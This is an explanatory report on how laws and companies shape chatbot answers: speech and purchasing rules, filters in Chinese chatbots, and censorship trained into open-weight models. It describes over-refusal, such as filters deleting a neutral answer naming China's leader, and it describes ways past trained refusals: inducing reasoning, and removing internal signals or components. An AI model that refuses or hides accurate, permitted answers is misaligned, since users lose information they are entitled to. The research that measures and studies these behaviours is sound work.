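Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code sets a penalty of up to five years in prison for publicly approving of, denying or playing down Nazi genocide in a way likely to disturb the peace. France's Gayssot Act of 1990 sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for contesting the crimes against humanity tried at Nuremberg. Both laws apply after publication. As in Russia, they apply to speakers, and it remains unsettled how far a model's developer counts as one.

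A French case will test how speech law applies to language models. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were used to disinfect prisoners against typhus, a standard claim of Holocaust deniers. Paris prosecutors added the statement to an existing investigation of X, and Grok's account later posted a correction. Public embarrassment would have been enough to prompt the correction, even without the investigation. Most large developers already train their models not to deny the Holocaust, so it is hard to find an answer that the law alone has changed.

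The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected and, in some circumstances, to have data erased. Defamation law lets them sue over false statements that damage their reputation. A search engine can satisfy an erasure request by removing a link, but a language model does not store a person's biography in one place where an engineer can delete it. Retraining is expensive, so developers may be tempted to filter the person's name out of the model's output instead.

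OpenAI seems to have blocked ChatGPT from writing a few people's names. In late 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT broke off with an error whenever it was about to write certain names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after ChatGPT falsely described him as a convicted criminal in a bribery scandal that he had in fact exposed. Another was David Mayer, a name that OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged by mistake. Blocking a name stops the false statement, but it also suppresses true ones and affects everybody who shares the name. Defamation claims against AI companies do not always succeed. In 2025 a court in the American state of Georgia rejected a radio host's claim over an invented ChatGPT answer.

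The EU's sanctions on Russian state media restrict particular sources. In March 2022 the Council of the EU prohibited operators from broadcasting RT and Sputnik or helping others to do so, and it has since added more outlets. The European Commission told search engines that this required them to remove the outlets from results shown in the EU. The regulation predates ChatGPT and does not mention training or retrieval. The same duty plausibly applies to a chatbot that links to RT articles, because it is doing much the same thing as a search engine. Training a model on old RT articles is further from anything the regulation describes, because the model does not necessarily reproduce them.

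EU sanctions have not kept banned Russian outlets out of chatbots' answers. The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources* describes tests by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation. The institute put 300 prompts about the war in Ukraine to ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek in five European languages. In 18% of the answers, the chatbots cited Russian state-linked sources, including outlets banned in the EU. That figure also covers sources the EU has not banned, so it is not a rate of violations.

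The Latvian company Tilde went well beyond what the sanctions require when it built an open-weight model for 34 languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues, 2026), the company removed websites from its training data that European authorities had restricted for propaganda, using lists such as that of Latvia's media regulator. It still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western material in the remaining Russian text, so it sorted the Russian documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted the groups whose keywords related to geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the total.

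Sorting by vocabulary cannot distinguish propaganda from criticism of it, so the deletion probably also removed independent Russian journalism about the war and accurate writing about gay people. No government required the deletion, so it is not state-mandated censorship, but it may cause a similar loss of knowledge for users who ask the model in Russian about the war.

### Purchasing conditions in the United States

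On 23 July 2025, President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), which allows federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two principles. "Truth-seeking" requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models not to manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

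The order binds agencies directly and companies through their contracts. It applies at purchase and throughout the contract. If an agency ends a contract because the vendor has not complied, the vendor must pay to remove the model. The order does not cover the private market, where, in its words, the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models.

OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), guidance from the White House budget office, implements the principles by requiring every vendor to supply an acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, resources for users and a way to report bad answers. Agencies can also ask about system prompts, the kinds of output that filters restrict, and any changes made to comply with another government's regulations. A vendor's answer about those changes could reveal Chinese or Emirati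 restrictions in a product offered to an American agency, if the vendor knows about them and answers honestly. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

Later documents differ in how strict they are. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs much of the government's purchasing, issued a standard contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the clause dropped the draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead asks contractors for "reasonable efforts" to make the model factual and objective. But the government kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time. Formal rulemaking is still to come, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases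 Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The day after the clause took effect, the Pentagon told acquisition staff in a memo that compliance with the White House principles was mandatory and gave them template contract language, according to *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026).

None of these documents compares a model's answers before and after the order. Companies have also been adjusting how their models handle politics for their own reasons, so a change since July 2025 may not be due to the order.

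### Which rules count as topic censorship

The definition of topic censorship covers only restrictions that a government compels and that apply to the model or the service around it, whether or not they are justified.

Russia most clearly meets the definition of state-mandated topic censorship. The state made some answers dangerous and left companies to find the boundary, as China does under the Interim Measures. No Russian law orders a chatbot to refuse questions about Bucha, and senior officials complained when chatbots did, but refusals that go further than officials wanted are still over-refusals caused by the law. The UAE will also meet the definition if OpenAI carries out its plan. Turkey meets it for the 50 posts, but any effect on the model itself is unproven. Thailand's law could easily produce censorship, but a refusal in Australia does not show that it has.

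Laws against Holocaust denial are the hardest to classify. The argument for counting them as topic censorship is that Germany and France forbid a particular account of history, and a company that trains its model to comply is restricting a subject because a state requires it. Excluding them because the banned claim is false would let every government exempt its own rules, since Russia also describes its law as a ban on false information. The argument against is that these laws still allow people to discuss the Holocaust. A user in Berlin can ask a chatbot how many people died at Auschwitz, who ordered the killings and what deniers claim, and get a full answer to each.

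The first argument is right about the definition, because a model changed to satisfy these laws has undergone a state-mandated restriction, however narrow. The second is right that the restriction does little damage to knowledge, because it removes a falsehood and leaves the documented record in place, whereas refusals about Bucha withhold that record. Independent courts can also check how prosecutors apply the German and French laws.

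Erasure and defamation claims usually fall outside the definition, because a private person starts them and the state has no preferred account to protect. They come closer when a politician uses them against accurate reporting. The EU sanctions ban particular outlets but not discussion of the war, so they are better described as source censorship. This distinction is weaker for questions about what the Russian government has claimed, because the banned outlets are primary evidence of those claims.

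Critics of the American order can point out that it names one political tendency as the example of dogma, and that its objections include the incorporation of concepts such as "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias". Researchers study both, so a vendor that wants to keep a federal contract might train its model to avoid them. If it sells the same model to everyone, the public would also get a model that avoids these topics. Defenders can reply that every customer chooses what to buy, that the order requires accuracy, and that it permits ideological judgments when the vendor discloses them. A company can also refuse the contract and keep selling to others, whereas it cannot opt out of a criminal law.

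On current evidence, the order is not topic censorship, because it does not compel companies and nobody has shown that it has removed anything from a model's answers. The order would be much harder to defend if federal testers started marking accurate statements about racism as ideological and companies retrained their public models in response.

| Rule | What it forbids or requires | Whom it binds | When it applies | Evidence of effect on answers | Topic censorship? |
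|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, speech laws | Bans "false" claims about the army, "extremist" material and LGBT "propaganda" | Whoever spreads the material | After publication | Refusals by Russian models; a Yandex manager hinted at legal risk | Yes |
| Russia, 2026 AI law | Requires conformity with law and "traditional values" | Developers seeking approved status | Before approval | None yet | Likely, depending on the tests |
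| Turkey, Grok order | Blocks 50 posts | X | After publication | X deleted or hid posts; effect on the model unproven | Yes for the posts |
| Thailand, Section 112 | Bans insults to the monarchy | Anyone | After publication | A refusal that cited the law, cause unknown | Unproven |
| UAE, cybercrime law | Bans mockery of the state and its founders | Anyone who publishes online | After publication | OpenAI's stated plan | Yes, if OpenAI carries it out |
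| India, 2024 advisories | Warn against bias and harm to elections | Platforms | Before release for two weeks, then after | Google limited election answers, perhaps for other reasons | Unproven |
| Vietnam, AI and cybersecurity laws | Ban harmful fakes and anti-state propaganda | Users and service providers | Mainly after publication | None | Possible |
| Germany and France | Ban Holocaust denial | Whoever makes the statement | After publication | Grok's correction, with other possible causes | Yes in form, but narrow |
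| EU erasure and national defamation law | Protect individuals' data and reputation | Companies that process or publish the data | After a request or claim | ChatGPT blocked some names | Usually not |
| EU sanctions on Russian media | Ban distribution of listed outlets | Operators in the EU | Continuously | Chatbots still cite such outlets | Restricts sources, not a subject |
| US Order 14319 | Requires "truth-seeking" and "neutrality" | Agencies, and vendors by contract | At purchase and during the contract | None | Not on present evidence |

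### Blocking by country

A company that obeys one of these rules has to choose where the restriction applies. A social network can delete a post worldwide or hide it only from users in one country, which is called geo-blocking. In Turkey, X deleted some of Grok's posts and geo-blocked others. The Oversight Board describes geo-blocking as a less restrictive way to comply with national laws that conflict with human rights standards, because the content stays available elsewhere.

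A chatbot is harder to block this way because the offending answer does not exist until a user asks for it. The operator has to estimate the user's location, usually from the IP address, the account's registered country or the payment details. It can then apply an extra filter for that country, add an instruction to the system prompt, or send the question to a separately trained model. A filter is the easiest of these to limit to one country and to remove. If the UAE repealed a rule, OpenAI could delete the matching filter that day.

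Courts have faced the same choice between regional and worldwide removal with older services. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a search engine granting an erasure request must remove the link from its European versions, but that EU law does not require removal worldwide. A few days later, in a case against Facebook, the same court held that EU law does not stop a national court from ordering worldwide removal of defamatory posts. Blocking content by country is therefore common in Europe, but it may not always satisfy a court.

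Applying rules by user location also has technical limits. A traveller may get the wrong country's rules, and a virtual private network, which makes a user appear to be somewhere else, defeats most location checks. When another company uses a model through an API, the maker may see only the location of that company's server. The method does not work for downloaded weights, because the maker no longer knows who is using the model or where. Where rules require testing a model's direct output, as China's 2025 standard does, the maker would need a separate model for that market.

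The strongest objection to blocking by country is political. It protects everyone except the people whose government is censoring them, and because it makes compliance easier, it may encourage companies to accept demands they would otherwise fight. The alternative may be to leave the country, which Spotify was considering in 2025 under pressure from Turkish officials over its playlists, according to Global Voices. Withdrawing denies the government its censored service but also deprives users there of the uncensored answers.

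The Oversight Board recommends that companies tell users when a legal restriction or government pressure has shaped an answer, and name the country and the restriction. Such a notice takes little effort to add and reduces the harm, because a user in Dubai who sees it at least knows to look elsewhere.

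## Filters that block questions and answers in live Chinese chatbots

Under the Interim Measures, a company is responsible for its chatbot's answers as if it had written them, but training cannot guarantee what a model will write. A model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and picks one partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen, Alibaba's chatbot, five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang had lost his post as China's foreign minister. One answer denied the dismissal and called it a "normal cadre rotation exchange". The other four cited the official announcement and reports of an extramarital affair.

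Even if a trained model gave acceptable answers to 999 out of every 1,000 sensitive questions, a service that received a million such questions a day would still produce 1,000 forbidden answers daily.

A harmless question can also produce a forbidden answer. In 2025 Reporters Without Borders, the press freedom group that published *Controlling information in the age of AI*, asked DeepSeek for a list of Chinese Nobel laureates. The chatbot named several scientists, but when it reached the letters "Liu", the start of Liu Xiaobo's name, the whole text vanished. The question mentions no dissident, so a filter that checked only questions would have let it through.

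Companies therefore check both questions and answers with software outside the model. These filters also help companies comply with the Chinese central government's Interim Measures, which require them to stop and remove illegal content. A filter can do both within seconds, whereas retraining the model takes much longer.

### How an answer disappears from the screen

In a conference talk, Ablove and colleagues traced the request "Tell me about mass surveillance in China" through Qwen. The input filter checked it first. If the filter had blocked it, Qwen would have rejected the request before searching the web or writing anything. The request passed, and Qwen sent the browser a list of web pages, including ones from Wikipedia and Human Rights Watch.

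The model then began to answer, and the server sent the text to the browser a few words at a time. The answer had described the surveillance of Muslim communities in Xinjiang and was beginning to discuss the cameras in Chinese cities when the output filter stopped it. The server sent the error code "data_inspection_failed", and the page displayed a warning that the output "may contain inappropriate content".

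Answers can disappear after users have seen them because companies show them before the filter has finished checking. Holding back each answer until the check was complete would make users wait for every reply, including harmless ones. In one case, DW, Germany's international broadcaster, saw DeepSeek delete a finished answer about Taiwan's status seconds after showing it, even though the answer noted that Taiwan is not widely recognised as a sovereign state.

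Alibaba has published a filter for this kind of checking. The filter, described in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), receives the user's question at the same time as the chatbot does and labels it safe, unsafe or controversial. The operator's software then decides whether to continue. If it does, the filter labels each token of the answer as the chatbot produces it, and flags the answer once two tokens in a row look unsafe or controversial. Zhao and colleagues tested it on 813 answers in which people had marked the first unsafe sentence. The filter first flagged the answer within that sentence about 86% of the time. They acknowledge that it can make more mistakes than a filter that reads the whole answer, because it has to judge a phrase before seeing what follows.

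The written definition of Qwen3Guard's "Politically Sensitive Topics" category covers only deliberate falsehoods about history, public figures or government actions. However, Zhao and colleagues tested the category with a private set of Chinese political questions and answers, so outsiders cannot check whether it also marks true statements as harmful. On the questions, the largest Qwen3Guard model scored 88.6 in its strict mode, on a 100-point scale that penalises both misses and false alarms. Seven other filter models scored between 5.7 and 48.3. They may have scored lower because their developers define harmful political speech differently or did not train them on the subject. Zhao and colleagues do not say whether Alibaba's own chatbot uses Qwen3Guard.

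### A test of five chatbots

Ablove and colleagues made the most detailed measurements of these filters and presented their study at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS) in February 2026. With three experts on Chinese censorship, they chose 80 questions likely to trigger it. They wrote each question in English, in the simplified Chinese characters used on the mainland and in the traditional characters used in Taiwan, for a total of 240 versions.

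A program typed each version into the websites of Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Kimi and Qwen, with web search switched on. It opened a new chat each time so that earlier questions could not affect the answer. The researchers repeated the test five times between 9 and 16 March 2025, for a total of 6,000 attempts. They saved the text on the screen and decrypted the data sent between the browser and the server to compare what each service sent with what the user saw.

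The table shows how many versions each service blocked in at least one of the five runs. It excludes refusals that the model wrote itself.

| Service | English (of 80) | Simplified Chinese (of 80) | Traditional Chinese (of 80) | Total (of 240) | Stage with the most blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu-Chat | 59 | 61 | 66 | 186 | Output (79%) |
| Kimi | 37 | 39 | 41 | 117 | Output (53%) |
| DeepSeek | 28 | 30 | 30 | 88 | Output (62%) |
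| Qwen | 16 | 24 | 22 | 62 | Input (74%) |
| Doubao | 3 | 5 | 6 | 14 | Input (89%) |

Counting every attempt gives lower rates. Baidu-Chat blocked 504 of 1,200 attempts, or 42%, while Kimi blocked 32% and DeepSeek 19%. Experts chose the questions because they expected censorship, so these rates do not show how often an ordinary user runs into a filter.

Doubao's low total in the table could come from a lenient filter, but a filter also blocks little if the model has already learned to refuse questions or answer them cautiously. Either or both could explain the total, so the table doesn't show that Doubao is the most open of the five chatbots.

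### Why input blocks were consistent and output blocks were not

An input filter with a fixed rule gives the same result each time someone asks the same question, because it checks the same text. The filters in DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and Doubao all behaved this way. Qwen's, for example, blocked 33 versions in all five runs, 165 times in total. Baidu-Chat was the exception, with only one input block in the whole test, though it stopped some questions a moment later while preparing a web search.

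The input filters also seem to depend on wording. Qwen, DeepSeek and Doubao each blocked exactly the same questions in simplified and traditional Chinese, but a largely different set in English. Qwen's input filter blocked the English versions of two of the three questions about disputed sovereignty, but Qwen answered the Chinese versions of both in full more often than not. Separate rules for each language would explain this better than a filter that judges what a question means.

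Four services blocked "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" in both forms of Chinese. They also blocked "What does 'May 35th' mean?", which uses a coded name for 4 June, the date of the massacre. The companies had evidently tracked how people avoid older filters as well as the official names of events.

An output filter has to check a new text each time, because the model rarely writes the same answer twice. Ablove and colleagues found 349 cases in which a service blocked a version at the output stage at least once, counting a version separately for each service that blocked it. The service blocked the output in all five runs in only 29 of these cases (about 8%).

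A simple calculation shows why we should expect a low figure. If half of a model's answers to a question contain something the filter forbids, and the answers are independent, the filter has about a 3% chance of blocking all five answers (0.5 to the fifth power) and about a 97% chance of blocking at least one. Even if 90% of the answers contained forbidden material, the filter would block all five only 59% of the time.

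Output filters are therefore most likely to block a question consistently when its answers almost always contain the same sensitive words. For example, asking Baidu-Chat about the sources of tension between the United States and China prompts the model to discuss territorial disputes in the South China Sea. Because blocking is inconsistent, someone who tests a question once and gets an answer cannot conclude that the service allows the subject. Ablove and colleagues found that both input and output filters were fallible.

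### Refusing to name China's leader

DeepSeek also blocked its own answer to "Who is the leader of China?" in at least four of the five runs in each language. Kimi blocked the question itself in simplified Chinese but not in traditional Chinese.

In one Qwen run, the network traffic contained a complete and unremarkable answer. It identified Xi Jinping as president and said that his position in the Communist Party gave him significant influence. The user saw only a message about a connection problem and inappropriate content.

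This is over-refusal, since the Interim Measures do not forbid naming the president. The filters probably react to Xi's name regardless of what the answer says about him. When Reporters Without Borders asked DeepSeek to compare the leadership styles of Xi, Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin, the answer similarly appeared and then vanished. A company could allow neutral statements about Xi, but blocking his name is safer because the company doesn't have to decide which statements are neutral and risk getting one wrong.

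China's official limit on unnecessary refusals may not prevent filters from blocking correct answers. Under the 2025 national standard, assessors judge generated content by the model's direct output. If they count refusals the same way, Qwen's model would pass on this question because it gave the right answer, even though the user never received it.

### What the network traffic revealed

To a user, a block by a filter can look just like a refusal that the model has learned. When DeepSeek's input filter blocked a question, the user saw only DeepSeek's stock phrase about its "current scope". The network traffic revealed the filter, because blocked exchanges ended with the code "content_filter" instead of the usual "stop". Qwen's error code also indicated whether the filter had blocked the input or the output.

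Doubao and Baidu-Chat sent no such codes, so the researchers relied on indirect signs, such as a pop-up message suggesting a new topic. Doubao's filter used a Chinese sentence meaning "Sorry, I can't answer your question", while a refusal written by its model began "I can't answer this question". A reader could not reliably tell the two apart. Repeated wording does not show that a filter produced the message either, because the models' own refusals also used the same text every time.

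Baidu-Chat hid its output blocks most thoroughly. It sent the whole answer to the browser but displayed only the beginning, sometimes just a word or two. In one case, the visible part described Mao Zedong's Cultural Revolution as a change "from agricultural civilization to industrial civilization". The hidden part added that Mao had used the movement to consolidate his power and that the Party had become more authoritarian. Someone testing the service from the screen alone would have blamed the model for leaving out facts that other software had cut.

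Baidu-Chat's traffic also included a setting called "needClearHistory", which the service switched on whenever it blocked a question before searching. Pan and Xu saw Ernie Bot, another Baidu chatbot, erase whole conversations from the user's history, which fits the setting's name.

The error codes identify a filter but do not show why it was triggered. Alibaba Cloud's instructions for developers show nearly the same code, "DataInspectionFailed", in response to a request for a plan to rob a bank. A developer cannot tell from this code whether criminal or political content triggered the filter.

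Users of apps that other companies build on Qwen may get even less information. Qianwen's *Content moderation, input/output guardrails, and responsible AI practices across all modalities* tells developers not to show users raw error messages. This is common advice in software design, but here it also removes the clearest sign that a filter has acted.

### The study's limits and later observations

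The NDSS study covers one week in March 2025 and chatbot versions that have since been replaced. Around the time of the study, Baidu-Chat started to offer DeepSeek's models alongside its own. Models can change as quickly as filters. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's V3 gave complete answers to 52% of its test questions in Chinese, compared with 30% for the original R1 and 2% for the May 2025 update of R1. If a model evades nearly every question, an output filter has less to remove, so a later test could find fewer blocks in a service that had become more restrictive.

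The main test also ran from the United States. Ablove and colleagues ran smaller tests in Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in February 2025 and found input blocking just as consistent. The companies therefore applied their filters to users abroad, whom the Interim Measures do not cover. The study did not test from mainland China, where the filters could be stricter.

*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* later reported that Qwen3 Max, a newer model, returned error 400 through the API in response to sensitive prompts. Qwen's website had used the same code for blocked inputs in 2025. Error 400 is a general code for a rejected request, but its appearance on sensitive prompts suggests that Alibaba was still filtering prompts before they reached the model.

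Answers were still disappearing in November 2026. AIthropology Lab's *The answers that disappear* (2026) describes a test of nine models with six questions about feminism in China, in Spanish and Chinese. The testers asked DeepSeek in Spanish whether Weibo, a Chinese social network, and similar platforms delete feminist posts or accounts. DeepSeek displayed its reasoning as it found 29 search results, opened five pages and wrote that the Cyberspace Administration of China targets "extreme feminism" in its clean-up campaigns. The familiar line about its "current scope" then replaced all of this.

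The information was accurate, and the regulator itself had published it when announcing a campaign in January 2025. AIthropology Lab did not examine the network traffic, but the disappearing text shows that a filter was involved, because only the software around a model can remove text that the user has already seen. The testers saw text disappear twice in one night of testing, so the test cannot show how often DeepSeek's filter acts or whether the filter has become stricter since 2025.

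## Restrictions trained into the model itself

Restrictions trained into a model remain when a user downloads it because they are stored in the same parameters as its knowledge and grammar. No separate set of parameters holds only the political restrictions, so the user cannot simply delete them. However, open weights make these restrictions easier to study. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot tell trained behaviour from external filtering in a closed system.

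### How a few examples attach an answer to a subject

Each post-training example adjusts the model's parameters to make a chosen response to a prompt more probable. The adjustment also affects responses to similar prompts, because the model represents questions with similar meanings as similar patterns of numbers. A developer who wants the model to give the official account of Taiwan therefore doesn't have to write an answer to every question about it.

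Naseh and colleagues measured how few examples it takes to train a model to censor a topic. They trained a small Alibaba model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 1,000 ordinary examples plus up to 30 questions about Taiwan with censored answers from DeepSeek's R1. They then asked it 200 other questions about Taiwan. Ten censored examples were enough for the model to censor 82% of its answers, and 30 raised this to 95.5%. When all ten examples ended in the same refusal sentence, the rate was 98.5%, perhaps because a fixed sentence is easier to learn.

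The extra examples barely changed the model's scores in mathematics and science, so a buyer who checked only standard benchmarks would not notice the censorship. However, the censorship spread to Chinese political subjects that the examples did not mention. A company that means to restrict one subject may therefore accidentally restrict related ones, which is one way over-refusal can arise.

This experiment shows that post-training could produce R1's behaviour, but not that DeepSeek trained R1 this way. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) looked for traces of such training in released models. They trained a second model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then searched for prompts on which the two still differed. The second model does not learn behaviour that ordinary prompts do not trigger,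 so the two differ on prompts that do trigger it. Qwen2.5 before and after post-training differed on subjects that are sensitive in China, while a comparable pair of Meta's Llama 2 models did not. This suggests that the difference came from post-training, although it cannot show what Alibaba intended.

### DeepSeek-R1 without DeepSeek's filters

To build their collection of censored prompts, Naseh and colleagues started with 1,965 articles that had disappeared from the Chinese internet but survived in the archive of China Digital Times, an independent news site. They used these articles to define 96 categories of sensitive subjects. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions on these subjects, and the researchers took many more from Twitter and Reddit posts. They discarded questions that any of three American models flagged as harmful, gave the rest to R1, and kept only those that R1 censored.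 This left about 10,030 prompts in English.

By design, the collection includes only questions that R1 censors, so it cannot show how often R1 censors questions about Chinese politics. For a better estimate, the researchers generated 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories. R1 censored all 30 in 66 categories, and the lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward. The categories still come from an archive of censored articles, so these rates do not describe Chinese politics in general.

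R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers. On the censored prompts, it skipped the reasoning and gave a stock answer. When the researchers induced it to start reasoning, it fully answered 97.9% of the prompts. The training thus seems to have attached a stock opening to certain questions without removing the knowledge needed to answer them. R1 also summarised and translated articles on the same subjects with no sign of censorship, so direct questions appear to be the main trigger.

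DeepSeek's general-purpose model V3, which contributed to R1's training, censored 13.4% of the 10,030 prompts. The comparison is biased against R1 because the researchers had already dropped any question that V3 would censor and R1 would answer. There were probably few such questions, given how much R1 censored in the test of 96 categories. The gap between the models suggests that DeepSeek added much of the restriction during R1's own training.

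DeepSeek also released six smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. It trained existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples. These models censored between 0.15% and 0.30% of the 10,030 prompts, which would suggest that they inherited almost none of the larger model's censorship.

A test in Chinese produced very different results. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* reports that human reviewers classed 78% of 32 Chinese answers from the 7-billion-parameter distilled model as propaganda and none as accurate. The reviewers counted any answer with a pro-government slant, whereas Naseh and colleagues had asked in English and counted only refusals and stock answers. The slant may not come from R1, because DeepSeek built this model on one of Alibaba's, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B gave propaganda in 94% of its answers to the same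 prompts.

A distilled model also seems to censor less when the model it starts from is uncensored. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, excluded a distilled model based on Meta's Llama because it produced falsehoods much less often than R1. They suggest the rate may be lower because Llama was uncensored to begin with.

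### Recognising a subject and choosing a response

Greg Frank's *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* divides a model's handling of a sensitive question into three steps. The model recognises the subject, selects a policy (such as answering, refusing or giving the official account), and produces text that follows the policy. These steps are a way of organising the evidence, and nobody has observed them as separate parts of a model.

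To study recognition, Frank used a linear probe. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers turns the text into a list of numbers called a hidden state, which has 4,096 numbers in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and labels the prompt "sensitive" if the total passes a threshold. Frank trained probes on 24 prompts about subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 24 matched prompts about other subjects. In all nine open-weight models, from five companies, the probes labelled every prompt correctly at every layer he tested.

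A perfect score on the training prompts proves nothing in this case. Call the hidden state for prompt *i* *x*ᵢ and its label *y*ᵢ. The probe can reproduce every label if there is a list of weights *w* such that

*w* · *x*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ for *i* = 1, …, 48.

Fitting the probe means solving 48 equations with 4,096 unknowns. Unless one hidden state is a linear combination of the others, a solution exists whatever the labels are. To check this, Frank trained some probes to separate questions about food from questions about technology, and others on the political prompts with randomly shuffled labels. Both sets of probes also scored 100%.

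A better test holds back a whole topic from training. Frank trained the probe on five topics, such as Tibet and Hong Kong, and tested it on a sixth, such as Tiananmen. A probe that had only memorised its training prompts would do no better than chance. The probes' average scores in eight models ranged from 93.8% to 100%. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored about 50% on prompts they had not seen. The models therefore represent something that these political subjects have in common.

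The exact percentages are less certain because two of the six topics had only one sensitive prompt and one matched prompt each, and Frank picked the best layer after seeing the results. Averaging over a fixed range of middle layers instead lowered the score from 94.8% to 78.8% for GLM-4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and from 99.0% to 83.3% for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini.

A model has to recognise a subject to answer accurately, so recognition is not a sign of censorship. The models differed much more in what they did after recognising a subject. For each of four models, human reviewers classified 32 answers to Chinese prompts. An answer could fall into several categories, so the rows can add up to more than 100%.

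| Model | Refused | Accurate | Evasive | Propaganda | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Alibaba) | 0% | 3% | 12% | 94% | 22% |
| R1, distilled 7B (DeepSeek) | 0% | 0% | 41% | 78% | 34% |
| GLM-4-9B (Zhipu) | 12% | 88% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini (Microsoft) | 0% | 34% | 59% | 9% | 19% |

GLM-4 gave mostly accurate answers although its developer is Chinese, so a model's country of origin does not determine how it will respond. Phi-4-mini was evasive more often than any of the Chinese models. An auditor who counted only refusals would have ranked GLM-4 the most censored of the four models.

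### What happens when researchers alter a model

A probe can show that a signal is present but not that it affects the answer. Frank therefore removed the signal for political sensitivity from four models and compared their answers before and after.

The altered versions of GLM-4, the distilled R1 and Phi-4-mini never named the wrong event, and Frank concludes that removing the signal produces accurate answers. But the improvement was small. Among the 32 answers that people checked from each condition, accurate answers rose from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell from six to four. These three models had refused few of the prompts before the change, so there was little refusal to remove.

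Qwen3-8B stopped refusing but gave wrong facts. It described Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen, and Waterloo instead of the Hundred Flowers campaign, Mao Zedong's brief invitation to criticise the Party in the 1950s. Of 96 answers, 39% named the wrong event, another 20% gave the wrong date, and only 1% were accurate. Frank attributes this to the model storing the signal together with the facts, so that removing the signal damages the facts. The strength of the alteration may also have contributed, because some of the 96 answers came from settings strong enough to make the text incoherent. Under either explanation, a model that no longer refuses a question may still give a fluent but wrong answer.

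Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, found a similar signal with a different method. Their software compares the internal activity of two models and separates the recurring patterns they share from those that only one has. They did not set it to look for political content, but when they compared Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the patterns exclusive to Qwen tracked alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening or weakening that pattern switched censorship and pro-government statements on and off.

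The same comparison found a pattern in Llama for "American exceptionalism", and strengthening it made the model assert American superiority. No law requires Meta to train that into a model, so a national slant inside a model does not by itself show that a state ordered it.

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) then looked for the parts of a model that turn recognition into refusal. In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Google's Gemma-2-2B, a small component in the middle layers seems to start the process, and many later components strengthen it. Disabling a single component was not enough to stop refusals. In one test, Phi-4-mini normally refused all 33 harmful requests. It still refused 32 with the starting component disabled, but only eight with ten components disabled across several layers. The test included no political questions, so it is better evidence about refusal in general than about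 censorship.

The same work shows that an average refusal rate can hide a complete block on one subject. Qwen3-8B refused nine of 120 prompts across 15 political categories, or 7.5%. It refused all eight prompts about Tiananmen but only one of the other 112.

A developer might want to remove either censorship or ordinary safety refusals and keep the other, which makes it useful to know whether both depend on the same parts of a model. In four of the five models that Frank compared, the signals for political sensitivity and for harmful requests were almost unrelated. However, altering the safety signal in Qwen3-8B also reduced its political refusals, so changing one behaviour may still affect the other even when their signals are unrelated.

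### From refusal to reframing

Two studies of Alibaba's Qwen models suggest that newer versions refuse less often but more often frame their answers to fit the government's account. Frank put 16 Chinese prompts to four text models. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored the answers from 1 (neutral and informative) to 5 (official talking points that deny established facts), and refusals were left out of the average. Yang and colleagues collected 2,412 responses from each of four generations that can also interpret images, and measured the share that advanced the government's account.

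| Model | Type | Refused | Reframing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Text | 6% (1 of 16) | 4.33 out of 5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Text | 25% (4 of 16) | 4.83 out of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Text | 0% | 5.00 out of 5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Text | 0% | 5.00 out of 5 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | Text and images | 9.0% | 4.8% of responses |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Text and images | 5.4% | 7.2% of responses |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Text and images | 2.0% | 21.4% of responses |
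| Qwen3.5-9B | Text and images | 4.6% | 33.0% of responses |

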